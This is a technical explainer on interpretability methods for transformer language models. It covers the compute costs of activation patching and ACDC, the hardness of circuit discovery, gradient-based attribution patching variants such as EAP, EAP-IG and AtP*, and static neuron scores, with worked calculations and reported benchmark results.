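It is hard to tell how learning to write intermediate steps changes a pretrained model internally, because the model has already seen so much text. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial facts. Some models learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write the intermediate steps first. The test questions required combining facts about entities that the models had seen only in individual facts during training.

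On two-hop composition, which works like the Dallas query, accuracy was 100% for the models that wrote out their steps and 0% for the answer-only models. On sorting three items, it was 92% and 18%, respectively. Neither kind of model could find the one entity that satisfies several conditions. With two conditions, the model that wrote out its steps got 93% of the intermediate results right but only 1% of the final answers.

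Pengmei and colleagues then compared linear probes with causal tracing. The two methods gave different results on the comparison task, which asks for the entity with the highest or lowest value. In the answer-only model, a probe could not decode the answer from early layers and did best near the output, but causal tracing found that the states that mattered for the answer were mainly in layers 1 to 7. Those early states probably held the information that later layers used to work out the answer, which would make them causally important before the answer could be decoded.

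In the model that wrote its steps, a probe could read the answer at every depth, but tracing found no clear link between any particular token and the answer. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that training on written steps shifts the computation towards earlier and more distributed representations. They may be right, but the lack of a clear link is weak evidence, because once the steps are in the context, the answer may depend on several written values together, and restoring one activation may not be enough to recover it.

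Tracing gave a clearer result on composition. In the model that wrote out its steps, the important states formed a sequence through the middle and upper layers, consistent with looking up one entity and then the next. There was no working answer-only model to compare it with, so the experiment can't show how training changed the mechanism.

Pengmei and colleagues also tracked whether the models' written steps agreed with their answers during training. On comparison and sorting, the models went through a period early in training when they often gave the right answer after incorrect steps. This mismatch was larger for harder tasks and disappeared with further training. While it lasted, the models could not have been getting all their answers by following the steps they wrote. The later agreement between steps and answers doesn't show that the models had started following the steps.

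## Why testing every part separately becomes expensive

Most of the experiments on multi-step reasoning intervened on whole layers or attention heads. Yu and Ananiadou say researchers usually apply causal tracing to hidden states rather than neurons because it requires running the model repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation. Testing neurons one at a time can't reduce that computation, as a short calculation shows.

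### The cost of one sweep

Suppose a researcher patches every unit of some kind separately. The number of forward passes is

passes = prompts × positions × units × noise samples

and the total cost is this number times the cost of one pass. The clean and corrupted runs that supply the activations add only a few passes per prompt. An experiment with counterfactual inputs needs no repeated noise, so the last factor is 1. In Meng and colleagues' study of GPT-2 XL it was 10.

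For each token, a forward pass uses every weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition. That makes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a 10-token prompt,

cost of one pass ≈ 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10 = 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP

At an assumed speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one pass takes 1.4 milliseconds. The table applies this time to the unit counts of Llama-7B, with one position and one corrupted version of each prompt. The times in the table are calculated rather than measured.

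| Unit | Number | Time for one prompt | Time for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks | 32 | 0.045 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 1.4 seconds | 24 minutes |
| MLP neurons | 352,256 | 490 seconds | 5.7 days |

A pass takes the same time whichever unit the researcher patches, so dividing the model into finer units makes exhaustive testing take longer, in proportion to the number of units. Testing all ten positions would increase the 5.7 days to 57, and using ten noise samples per prompt would increase that to more than a year and a half.

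Testing coarse units is fast even with these extra factors. On the same assumptions, restoring the residual stream in GPT-2 XL at 48 layers and ten positions, for 1,000 prompts with ten noise samples each, takes 4.8 million passes, or about 24 minutes. In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of faster alternatives to exhaustive patching, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also say that patching large components on short prompts is not a performance problem.

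### Batching, reuse and testing in groups

Batching means running many prompts, or many differently patched copies of one prompt, through the model together. This keeps the processor busy but doesn't reduce the number of operations. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 gigabytes, which the processor must read from memory on every pass. At an assumed 2 terabytes per second, this takes 7 milliseconds, five times as long as the arithmetic for ten tokens. Patching the neurons one pass at a time would take about 41 minutes per prompt, so the table's figure of 490 seconds is only achievable with good batching.

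Reusing earlier computation reduces the number of operations. Patching a unit in layer 20 changes nothing in the layers below, so a researcher can save the state of the unpatched run and restart from layer 20. For units spread evenly over the layers, this saves about half the work. In a decoder-only model, a patch also leaves all earlier positions unchanged. If the patched position is the last of ten tokens, the model recomputes only that token, which is a tenth of the work. Together, the two savings would reduce the time for testing the neurons at that position from 490 seconds to about 25. They save less at earlier positions, and over all ten positions they save a little under three-quarters of the work. Both savings apply equally to blocks and heads, so testing neurons still takes longer by the same factor.

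A researcher can save more computation by not testing every unit separately. Kramár and colleagues describe a method that patches fixed groups of units, then tests the members of the groups with the largest effects. The neurons of Llama-7B form 688 groups of 512. Testing every group and then every neuron in the ten strongest groups takes 688 + 5,120 = 5,808 passes, about a sixtieth of the number needed to test every neuron. Another method, subsampling, patches random subsets of units and estimates a unit's effect by comparing the subsets that contain it with those that don't.

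Both methods assume that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. If one neuron raises the right answer's logit by 2 and another in the same group lowers it by 2, their effects can cancel out and the group test can miss both. The assumption also fails when components back each other up, as heads A and B do in the earlier example, because patching them together shows an effect that patching each one separately does not.

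### How the cost grows with the length of the text

Written reasoning makes prompts much longer. Suppose a researcher keeps a written chain of reasoning fixed and asks how each unit at each position affects one answer token at the end. If the text has *T* tokens, there are *T* positions to test, and each pass has to process *T* tokens:

cost ≈ (*T* × units) × (2 × parameters × *T*) = 2 × parameters × units × *T*²

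Doubling the length of the text quadruples the compute required, so extending it from 10 tokens to 1,000 multiplies the compute by 10,000. The next table shows this growth for one text with every position tested. Its figures again come from arithmetic and assume that no computation is reused.

| Unit | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks | 0.45 seconds | 75 minutes |
| Attention heads | 14 seconds | 1.7 days |
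| MLP neurons | 82 minutes | 1.6 years |

The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens in the attention layers. In Llama-7B, that work adds about 4% at 1,000 tokens, but it grows with the square of the text's length within each pass, so for texts of tens of thousands of tokens the total would grow faster than *T*².

Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has 2.7 × 10⁹ neurons to test, counting each neuron once per position. Patching each of them once would take about 120 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Using many processors in parallel could shorten the wait but not reduce the amount of computation.

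Measuring the effect on several answer tokens doesn't have to add passes, because a forward pass produces a prediction at every position. One sweep can record how each patch changes the predictions for all the later tokens of the fixed text. A search like ACDC still has to start again for each answer, because it chooses what to remove based on a particular answer. Testing how the model would have continued after a patch also takes more passes, because the model has to write new text for each test, one token at a time.

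### Edges and the running time of ACDC

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of units. Neurons in the same layer can't affect one another, so only pairs in different layers count. In Llama-7B, 32 layers form 496 pairs, and each pair of layers contains 11,008 × 11,008 pairs of neurons:

496 × 11,008² ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁰ pairs

There are about 170,000 times as many pairs of neurons as single neurons. At the assumed speed, testing each pair once, at one position in one 10-token prompt, would take about 2.7 years.

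Nobody applies ACDC to a graph of this kind. Conmy and colleagues ran it on individual neurons, but only in their tiny compiled models, where it returned circuits without unnecessary parts. In GPT-2 small, when they treated each head as a single node, a search with 50 prompts took 8 minutes on one A100 processor. Larger searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. One likely reason is that the algorithm can skip the edges leading into a node once all the node's outgoing edges are gone, since the node can no longer affect the answer, and this happens less often when a search removes few edges.

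Bhaskar and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, timed ACDC on the 32,923-edge graph of GPT-2 small, running sentences from the indirect-object task on one H100 processor. It took 18,783 seconds (5.2 hours) with 200 examples and 40,759 seconds (11.3 hours) with 400. They gave no time for 100,000 examples because the run would have been too long. If the time per example stayed the same as in the 200-example run, it would take about 109 days.

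ACDC slows down quickly as models grow because a larger model has more edges to test and each test takes more computation. The graph for CodeLlama-13B has 3,872,820 edges, 118 times as many as in GPT-2 small, and each pass takes about 111 times as much computation because the model has about 111 times as many parameters. The same search in CodeLlama-13B would therefore take about 13,000 times as much computation, which would turn the 5.2 hours into nearly eight years on one processor. This is a rough extrapolation, and the actual ratio may be lower because small models often leave part of a processor idle.

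Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of openly available research models. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters. The task was narrow, since the model only had to repeat a token from earlier in the prompt. Even so, Bhaskar and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that ACDC cannot scale to billion-parameter models now looks too strong.

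Results from Makou and colleagues suggest that one search may not be enough. They drew the tokens for their prompts from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times in each condition. The circuits differed between bands and between runs in the same band, but edges found with one band generally worked for the others. They therefore recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select, which triples the computation if the search is run three times.

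Finding important components and keeping all their edges would take less computation than testing each edge. Makou and colleagues tested a form of this by preserving every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected outgoing edge. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with preserving only the selected edges. Much of the performance of some seemingly accurate circuits therefore came from edges that the search had rejected, so a claim about particular edges still requires testing those edges.

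### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Testing units one at a time is slow, but the time grows only in proportion to the number of units. Finding the best set of units is harder, because the units' separate scores don't determine what a set will do and there are too many sets to test them all. Llama-7B has about 8 × 10⁴⁸ sets of ten MLP neurons.

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. A list of 100 names has about 10^158 possible orders, yet a computer can sort it instantly. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a similarly efficient procedure could exist for finding circuits. They studied networks made only of MLP layers, with the neuron as the unit. One problem they considered is to find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same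 output as the whole network on a given input, if one exists.

They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a candidate is then difficult. It remains hard when the search is restricted to shallow networks or small circuits. It also remains hard if the researcher accepts a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one but wants a guarantee of how close it is.

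Adolfi and colleagues found similar results for related problems, including finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and finding a small set whose activations, patched in from a second input, produce that input's answer. Testing for redundancy, meaning whether the output stays the same when any *k* neurons in a given suspect set are removed, is also hard in general. It is more manageable than the other problems, though, because a researcher can test every subset when the suspect set is small.

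They also identified a weaker goal that can always be met, called a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal changes that output. A simple way to find one is to put the neurons in any order and remove more and more of them. If the full network gives the right answer and the empty one doesn't, the answer must change at some step. The neurons left just before that step form the circuit, and the next neuron removed is the one known to change the output. For 352,256 neurons, repeatedly halving the range finds such a step in about 19 tests. The drawback is that the circuit may contain thousands of neurons that do nothing.

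Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is suited to finding this weaker kind of circuit. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard. They think this explains why the circuits it finds can contain unnecessary parts or fail on inputs outside the test set.

The proofs concern the worst case, and a trained language model may not be one. Training could produce networks whose structure makes small circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods return unfaithful and inconsistent circuits. This evidence is weaker than the proofs, since those failures might come from poor methods rather than a hard problem. Problems in the same complexity class can also often be solved in practice. Programs for logical satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, work reasonably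 well, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating circuit questions about a single input into that form.

The hardness results also apply to circuits that must reproduce the network's output, which is a stricter standard than most researchers use. A researcher may be satisfied with a circuit that retains 90% of a logit difference, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether accepting an approximate output would make the search easier. Adding attention layers does not avoid the problem, because a transformer also contains MLPs, so the hardness results bear on any search for circuits among its neurons.

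A complete search is feasible when the units are coarse enough. The 32 MLP blocks of Llama-7B form 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets. At 1.4 milliseconds per pass, a researcher could test all of them on a single prompt in about 70 days. The 1,024 attention heads form about 10³⁰⁸ sets, so a complete search is infeasible even at the level of heads.

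## Estimating all effects at once with gradients

Exhaustive patching is slow because every unit needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effects of all the units from the same three passes. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an internal value changes by a tiny amount. The method assumes that this rate stays constant between the clean value and the corrupted one, and its errors come from cases where the rate changes.

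### From patching to a gradient

Let *a* be a unit's activation on the clean prompt, *a*′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and *M* the metric, such as a logit difference. If everything else about the clean run stays fixed, *M* depends only on the value of this one activation, and patching measures

effect = *M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*)

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve *M* with its tangent at *a*:

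*M*(*a*′) ≈ *M*(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*M*/∂*a*

Subtracting *M*(*a*) from both sides gives the estimate:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*M*/∂*a*

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the Dallas prompt and 0.5 on the same prompt about Chicago, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation is 0.4. The estimated effect of patching in the Chicago value is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. For an attention head, whose output is a vector, the researcher multiplies the change in each coordinate by its gradient and adds the results.

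The three passes are a forward pass on the corrupted prompt to get *a*′ for every unit, a forward pass on the clean prompt to get *a*, and a backward pass from *M* through the clean run to get the gradients. One backward pass is enough because *M* is a single number. The pass starts at *M* and uses the chain rule to compute each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it, so it produces a gradient for every activation. Scoring another unit takes only one more subtraction and multiplication.

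A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the method takes about as much as four forward passes per prompt. At the earlier assumed speed, that is 5.6 milliseconds for Llama-7B and a ten-token prompt, compared with 82 minutes for patching every neuron at every position, which is nearly 900,000 times as long. Saving the 2.7 × 10⁹ neuron activations for Chinchilla's 1,024-token prompt would take about 5.4 gigabytes of memory per run, at two bytes each.

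Attribution patching needs a separate backward pass for each metric, so, unlike a patching sweep, it must run one for each answer token the researcher wants to explain.

What the estimate measures also depends on which run supplies the gradient. A gradient from the clean run estimates the effect of patching in a corrupted value, which tests whether the unit is necessary, while a gradient from the corrupted run estimates the effect of restoring a clean value, as in causal tracing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that these two directions can find different units, because corruption misses units that have backups and restoration misses units that only work together. Even a perfect gradient estimate would miss the same units as patching in the same direction.

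### Scoring edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component *u* to component *v*,

estimated effect = (*u*′ − *u*) · ∂*M*/∂(input to *v*)

where *u* and *u*′ are the component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient is the same for all the edges into *v*, because the input to *v* is a sum and increasing any term of a sum has the same effect as increasing the total. The same three passes therefore supply everything needed to score all the edges. The circuit consists of the *k* edges with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.

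Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, the search that removes edges one at a time, on how well each recovered circuits that people had worked out by hand. EAP did best on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, while ACDC with the Kullback–Leibler divergence did best on completing Python documentation. EAP scored higher on average, although it only approximates the operation that ACDC carries out exactly.

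EAP was also far faster than ACDC. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) report that EAP took 4 seconds on GPT-2 small with 200 indirect-object examples and one H100 processor. Bhaskar and colleagues had timed ACDC at 5.2 hours with the same model, number of examples and type of processor.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

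The tangent is a poor guide when the metric levels off. Suppose that the metric is

*M*(*a*) = min(*a*, 1)

with *a* = 0 in the corrupted run and *a* = 3 in the clean run. The metric rises with *a* until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Restoring the clean activation raises it from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1.

At the corrupted point the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3, which is three times the true effect. At the clean point the curve is flat, so the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0, and the method misses a unit that accounts for the whole change.

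Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient over the path between the two values. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in 2017 to score a model's inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying that by the difference between the two values, 3, gives the true effect, 1. The result is exact because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. In practice, a computer can evaluate the gradient at only a limited number of points.

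| Gradient taken at | Average gradient | Estimate (true effect: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The corrupted point | 1 | 3 |
| The clean point | 0 | 0 |
| Both ends | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Five equally spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| Twenty equally spaced points | 6/20 | 0.9 |
| The whole path | 1/3 | 1 |

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, run the model forward and backward on each blend, and average the gradients:

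estimated effect = (*u*′ − *u*) · average over the blends of ∂*M*/∂(input to *v*)

They used five blends, which makes EAP-IG about five times as expensive as EAP. The cost still doesn't depend on the number of edges.

EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which EAP can't use. The divergence is zero in the unpatched clean run. Zero is its minimum, so every gradient there is zero, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. On a blended input the divergence is above its minimum, so the gradients are informative.

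The guarantee in the worked example doesn't apply to EAP-IG, because blending the embeddings changes all the activations at once, while patching an edge changes only one connection. A variant from Marks and colleagues (2024) blends the activations themselves, one group of components at a time. This is closer to the original idea, but it takes more compute as the model gets deeper. Hanna and colleagues found that it worked about as well as their own EAP-IG.

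They tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small and measured each circuit's faithfulness, or how much of the model's performance it retained. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six. Its faithfulness was about 0.1 higher in small circuits on the greater-than task, and at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size on naming the country of a given capital. EAP failed most badly on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, and the task requires that edge.

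On the indirect-object task, however, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, despite EAP-IG's better gradients, while a circuit built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

Most of EAP-IG's benefit may come from simply including the corrupted prompt's gradients. When Hanna and colleagues averaged the gradients from the two prompts, with no blends in between, EAP-IG beat this average on only one of the six tasks. Three blends worked nearly as well as larger numbers, although 20 to 300 are usually recommended for integrated gradients. This is probably because finding a good circuit depends on ranking the important edges near the top, which is possible even with inaccurate scores.

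Seth and colleagues also include EAP-GP in their software library, but they still recommend EAP-IG as the default. EAP-GP replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the model's gradients, and it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG with the same number of steps.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

AtP\*, a version of attribution patching by Kramár and colleagues, corrects two causes of missed units instead of averaging gradients along a path.

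The first correction deals with attention. A head's weights come from a softmax, which flattens out when nearly all the weight is on one token. Suppose a head compares two tokens and scores "Dallas" 7 higher than the other, giving it a weight of 0.999. Patching the key for "Dallas" lowers its score by 10, and its weight falls to 0.047, a drop of 0.95. The gradient at the starting point is about 0.0009, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.009, roughly a hundredth of the true change.

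AtP\* calculates the new attention weights exactly and applies the gradient only to what happens after them. A naive implementation would need a lot of computation on long prompts, because changing one key affects the weights at every later position. Kramár and colleagues found a formula that handles all the queries and keys with less computation than two forward passes.

The second correction deals with units whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel. In a hypothetical example, a neuron's direct contribution raises the metric by 2.0, but a later layer's response to the neuron lowers it by 1.8, so the true effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by only 11%, the estimated total effect is about zero, and the method misses the neuron.

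AtP\* addresses this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradients that pass through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that lowers the metric, the neuron's estimate becomes 2.0. In a 32-layer model where the other estimates stay at zero, the average is 2.0/31, or about 0.06. This is still less than the true effect, but it raises the neuron's ranking. Sharing intermediate results between the backward passes cuts GradDrop's computation by about half.

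The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that cancellation causes these misses. In one test, two of the three most important neurons that GradDrop recovered had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if their indirect effects cancelled most of their direct effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect routes.

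### Tests on neurons and attention

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored MLP neurons in some experiments and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in others, treating each token position separately. They used one prompt about which country Barcelona is in, with Beijing as the counterfactual, and one indirect-object sentence. They also used a pair of unrelated passages of ordinary text, a set of 120 indirect-object pairs, and prompts to be completed with "a" or "an".

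They measured the total computation needed to find the units with the largest true effects. Each method first ranked the units, and they then counted how many units they had to patch, in that order, to find all the ones with the largest effects. A ranking that puts one important unit far down the list therefore scores badly even if the rest is accurate.

Attribution patching needed much less computation than alternatives such as patching random subsets or fixed groups. AtP\* improved on it for single pairs of prompts. A test that required finding only 90% of the important units showed that AtP\* missed only a small minority of them. The methods worked only slightly less well on the unrelated passages, so they don't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

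GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because a neuron's effects rarely cancel on all of them. For a set of prompts, they recommend the method without corrections for neurons and with only the softmax correction for attention. For a single pair of prompts, they recommend the full AtP\*.

These results suggest that gradient estimates work best for neurons, which take the most compute to patch one by one. Patching a neuron usually changes the model less than patching a whole layer, so a linear approximation is more likely to be accurate. Kramár and colleagues are less confident about the estimates for whole layers, but ordinary patching usually takes little enough compute there to be practical.

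### How far the estimates agree with real patching

Syed and colleagues patched every edge of the small model used for the Python documentation task and compared the results with EAP's estimates. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so they conclude that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The slope alone doesn't support that conclusion. It equals the correlation times the ratio of the spread of the true effects to the spread of the estimates. The correlation is √0.27, or about 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the two spreads are almost equal and the low slope mostly reflects scatter. Some individual estimates were certainly far too large, especially for edges that start at the embeddings.

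EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tested, and EAP's correlation was lower on every task. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and both methods' errors were large compared with the difference between them. EAP-IG was better than EAP at identifying roughly the top 50 edges, but it ranked the full list less accurately. Its scores are therefore more useful for choosing candidate edges than for measuring their effects.

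Kramár and colleagues tested only the ranking of the units, not the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes. They recommend patching the top-ranked units to measure their effects. For Llama-7B, patching the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons on one prompt would take about 1.4 seconds at the assumed speed, compared with 490 seconds for all the neurons at one position. This check removes units whose effects the gradient overestimated, such as the one with a true effect of 1 and an estimate of 3.

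Checking only the shortlisted units can miss large effects elsewhere. To limit this risk, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining units, a method called subsampling. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on how large a missed effect could plausibly be. Like subsampling, the test is weakest where units interact strongly.

Patching one unit at a time also underestimates the effects of units that have backups. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about this, because a backup usually compensates for only part of the lost effect. They cite a figure of about 70%, which would leave about 30% of the original effect visible, whereas head B in the earlier example compensated fully.

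A shortlist of important units may also fail as a circuit. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-traced indirect-object circuit and found that its faithfulness was zero. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached only 51%. Recovering most of a known circuit is therefore weak evidence that the recovered circuit works, which also limits what we can conclude from the comparison with ACDC. Researchers still have to measure the faithfulness of the chosen edges as a set.

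### Using estimates to narrow a slower search

Gradient estimates can also shrink the graph before a more accurate method searches it. For the documentation task, Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept, and this recovered the hand-traced circuit better than EAP alone.

Gu and colleagues did the same with edge pruning, which learns a mask over all the edges. Their hybrid method, HAP, first uses EAP with a low threshold to discard only the edges that look least important, then learns which of the rest to keep. They compared HAP with EAP and edge pruning on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using circuits that each left out about 94% of the edges.

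| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Divergence from the full model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid took 46% less time than edge pruning, with slightly lower accuracy and almost the same divergence. It was still about 400 times slower than EAP. Nearly all of its time must have gone into the pruning step, so the time saved depends on how much EAP can safely remove beforehand.

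The low threshold mattered for the S-inhibition heads, which have small individual scores and affect the answer through the name movers. At the final circuit size, EAP alone left some of them out, while HAP kept all four. Syed and colleagues had also found that edges from these heads had scores clustered around zero. The early steps of a reasoning chain could have the same problem, since they influence the answer only through later steps.

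The evidence for the hybrid comes from only one task in one small model, and Gu and colleagues had not optimised the EAP threshold. The hybrid's usefulness for larger models is still conjecture.

### Finding routes without a counterfactual input

Attribution patching and its variants still need matched pairs of prompts. Seth and colleagues consider writing these pairs the main practical obstacle to using circuit discovery on new data. Replacing Dallas with Chicago is easy, but finding a natural counterpart for a long argument is much harder. Their library includes two methods that need only the original prompts. IBCircuit trains a mask that keeps the behaviour while letting through as little information as possible. CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the model without gradients.

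*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) presents a method that also avoids counterfactual inputs. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each attention head contributes to it at each position. Adding up the contributions of the heads in each layer gives a graph of which earlier positions and layers matter most to the stream at later ones.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models, used this method alongside path patching. It reports that information flow routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components. This is expected because, without a counterfactual, the graph also includes the processing that similar prompts share.

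A large contribution to the stream may also have no effect on the answer, so a route found this way needs to be checked by patching, as a gradient estimate does.

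## Scoring neurons from a single forward pass

To compute a static score, the researcher runs the model once on an ordinary prompt, records the activations, and calculates each neuron's importance from those activations and the model's weights. Unlike attribution patching, this requires no backward pass or matched second prompt.

Earlier studies of single neurons relied on gradients. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to look for neurons that express particular facts. Yu and Ananiadou argue that integrated gradients and causal tracing take too many forward and backward passes to cover the millions of neurons in a large model. Their argument is good against patching neurons one at a time but weaker against gradients, which score all the neurons together. A static score is still simpler, since it requires no counterfactual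 prompt and no path of values to average over.

### The rise in the answer's log probability

The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can separate one neuron's contribution from the rest. Let *v* be that contribution, meaning the neuron's activation times its output vector, and let *x* be the stream without it. The score that Yu and Ananiadou propose for an answer *w* is

score = log P(*w* | *x* + *v*) − log P(*w* | *x*)

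where P(*w* | *x*) is the probability of *w* after projecting *x* onto the vocabulary. For an MLP neuron, *x* is the stream that enters its MLP. The score therefore compares two projections from the middle of the model and leaves out everything that later layers do.

Logits add up, which allows a second way of writing the score. If *b*(*t*) is the amount that the neuron adds to the logit of token *t*, then

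score = *b*(*w*) − log Σ over *t* of P(*t* | *x*) · e^*b*(*t*)

The second term is a kind of average of what the neuron adds across the vocabulary, with more weight on tokens that are already likely. A neuron scores high only if it promotes the answer more than it promotes the other likely tokens.

In the earlier four-token example, the neuron that adds 1, 1, 1 and 3 to the logits raises the fourth token's probability from 0.64 to 0.93, so its score is log 0.93 − log 0.64, or about 0.37. The second formula gives the same result, 3 − log(0.36 × e + 0.64 × e³) ≈ 0.37.

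Another neuron in the same example adds 3, 1, 1 and 1, which raises the first token's probability from 0.03 to 0.20. This is a smaller rise than the fourth token's, but the score is about 1.8, nearly five times as high. Doubling this neuron's activation would raise the first token's probability to 0.64, while doubling it and reversing its sign would reduce the probability almost to zero. The size and sign of the activation therefore matter as well as the direction of the output vector.

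Scoring neurons by log probability instead of probability changes which layers appear important. Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the residual stream at the start of Llama-7B to the residual stream at the end. The log probability of the answer rose fairly steadily over the first 40 steps, while the probability rose mainly in the last 20. When they ranked neurons by the rise in probability, the top ones were all in layers 23 to 31. With log probability, they also found important neurons from layer 17 onwards.

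The scores of whole layers add up exactly to the total rise in log probability, because each layer starts where the previous one stopped. The scores of neurons add up only roughly. For questions whose answer is a language, the MLP layers in Llama-7B have a combined score of 1.74, while their neurons' scores sum to 2.5. The positive neuron scores alone sum to 77.4, so negative scores cancel nearly all of that total. Yu and Ananiadou point out that the top 100 MLP neurons' scores sum to about as much as those of all the neurons together. But the top 100 contribute only 6.4, or 8% of the positive total, so this comparison doesn't show that they produce most of the rise in log probability.

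Besides the forward pass, scoring requires projecting the output vectors of all 352,256 MLP neurons in Llama-7B onto 32,000 tokens. This takes about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP, as much as 660 forward passes on a ten-token prompt. At the speed assumed earlier, that is 0.9 seconds, compared with 490 seconds for patching every neuron at one position. Since the output vectors never change, a researcher could project them once and store the results, which would take up about 23 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Each new prompt would then need only scaling, addition and a softmax for each neuron.

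### What happens after removing ten neurons

Yu and Ananiadou compared their score with seven other static scores on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each question, they used each score to pick ten MLP neurons, set those neurons' weights to zero, and ran the model again. The table gives the average probability of the right answer over 3,141 sentences for Llama-7B and 1,350 for GPT-2 large.

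| Basis for choosing ten neurons | Llama-7B | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 21.5% | 7.1% |
| Rise in log probability | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Rise in probability | 10.0% | 3.7% |
| Log probability from the neuron alone | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Activation, weighted by the answer's rank in the projection | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Answer's rank in the projection | 18.1% | 5.8% |
| Length of the output vector | 21.3% | 7.1% |
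| Activation times length | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| Activation | 22.9% | 8.6% |

Removing ten of the model's several hundred thousand neurons more than halved the probability of the answer. Removing the ten most active neurons instead raised it slightly, presumably because many of them promoted other tokens, so activity alone is a poor guide to importance.

The best three scores gave similar results, and all of them measure how strongly a neuron promotes the answer. Removing high-scoring neurons should lower the answer's probability unless later layers compensate. The test shows that they usually don't, but it can't show whether removing ten other neurons with large indirect effects would have lowered the probability more. Yu and Ananiadou did not compare their score with causal or gradient-based methods, which they list as a limitation.

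### Value neurons and query neurons

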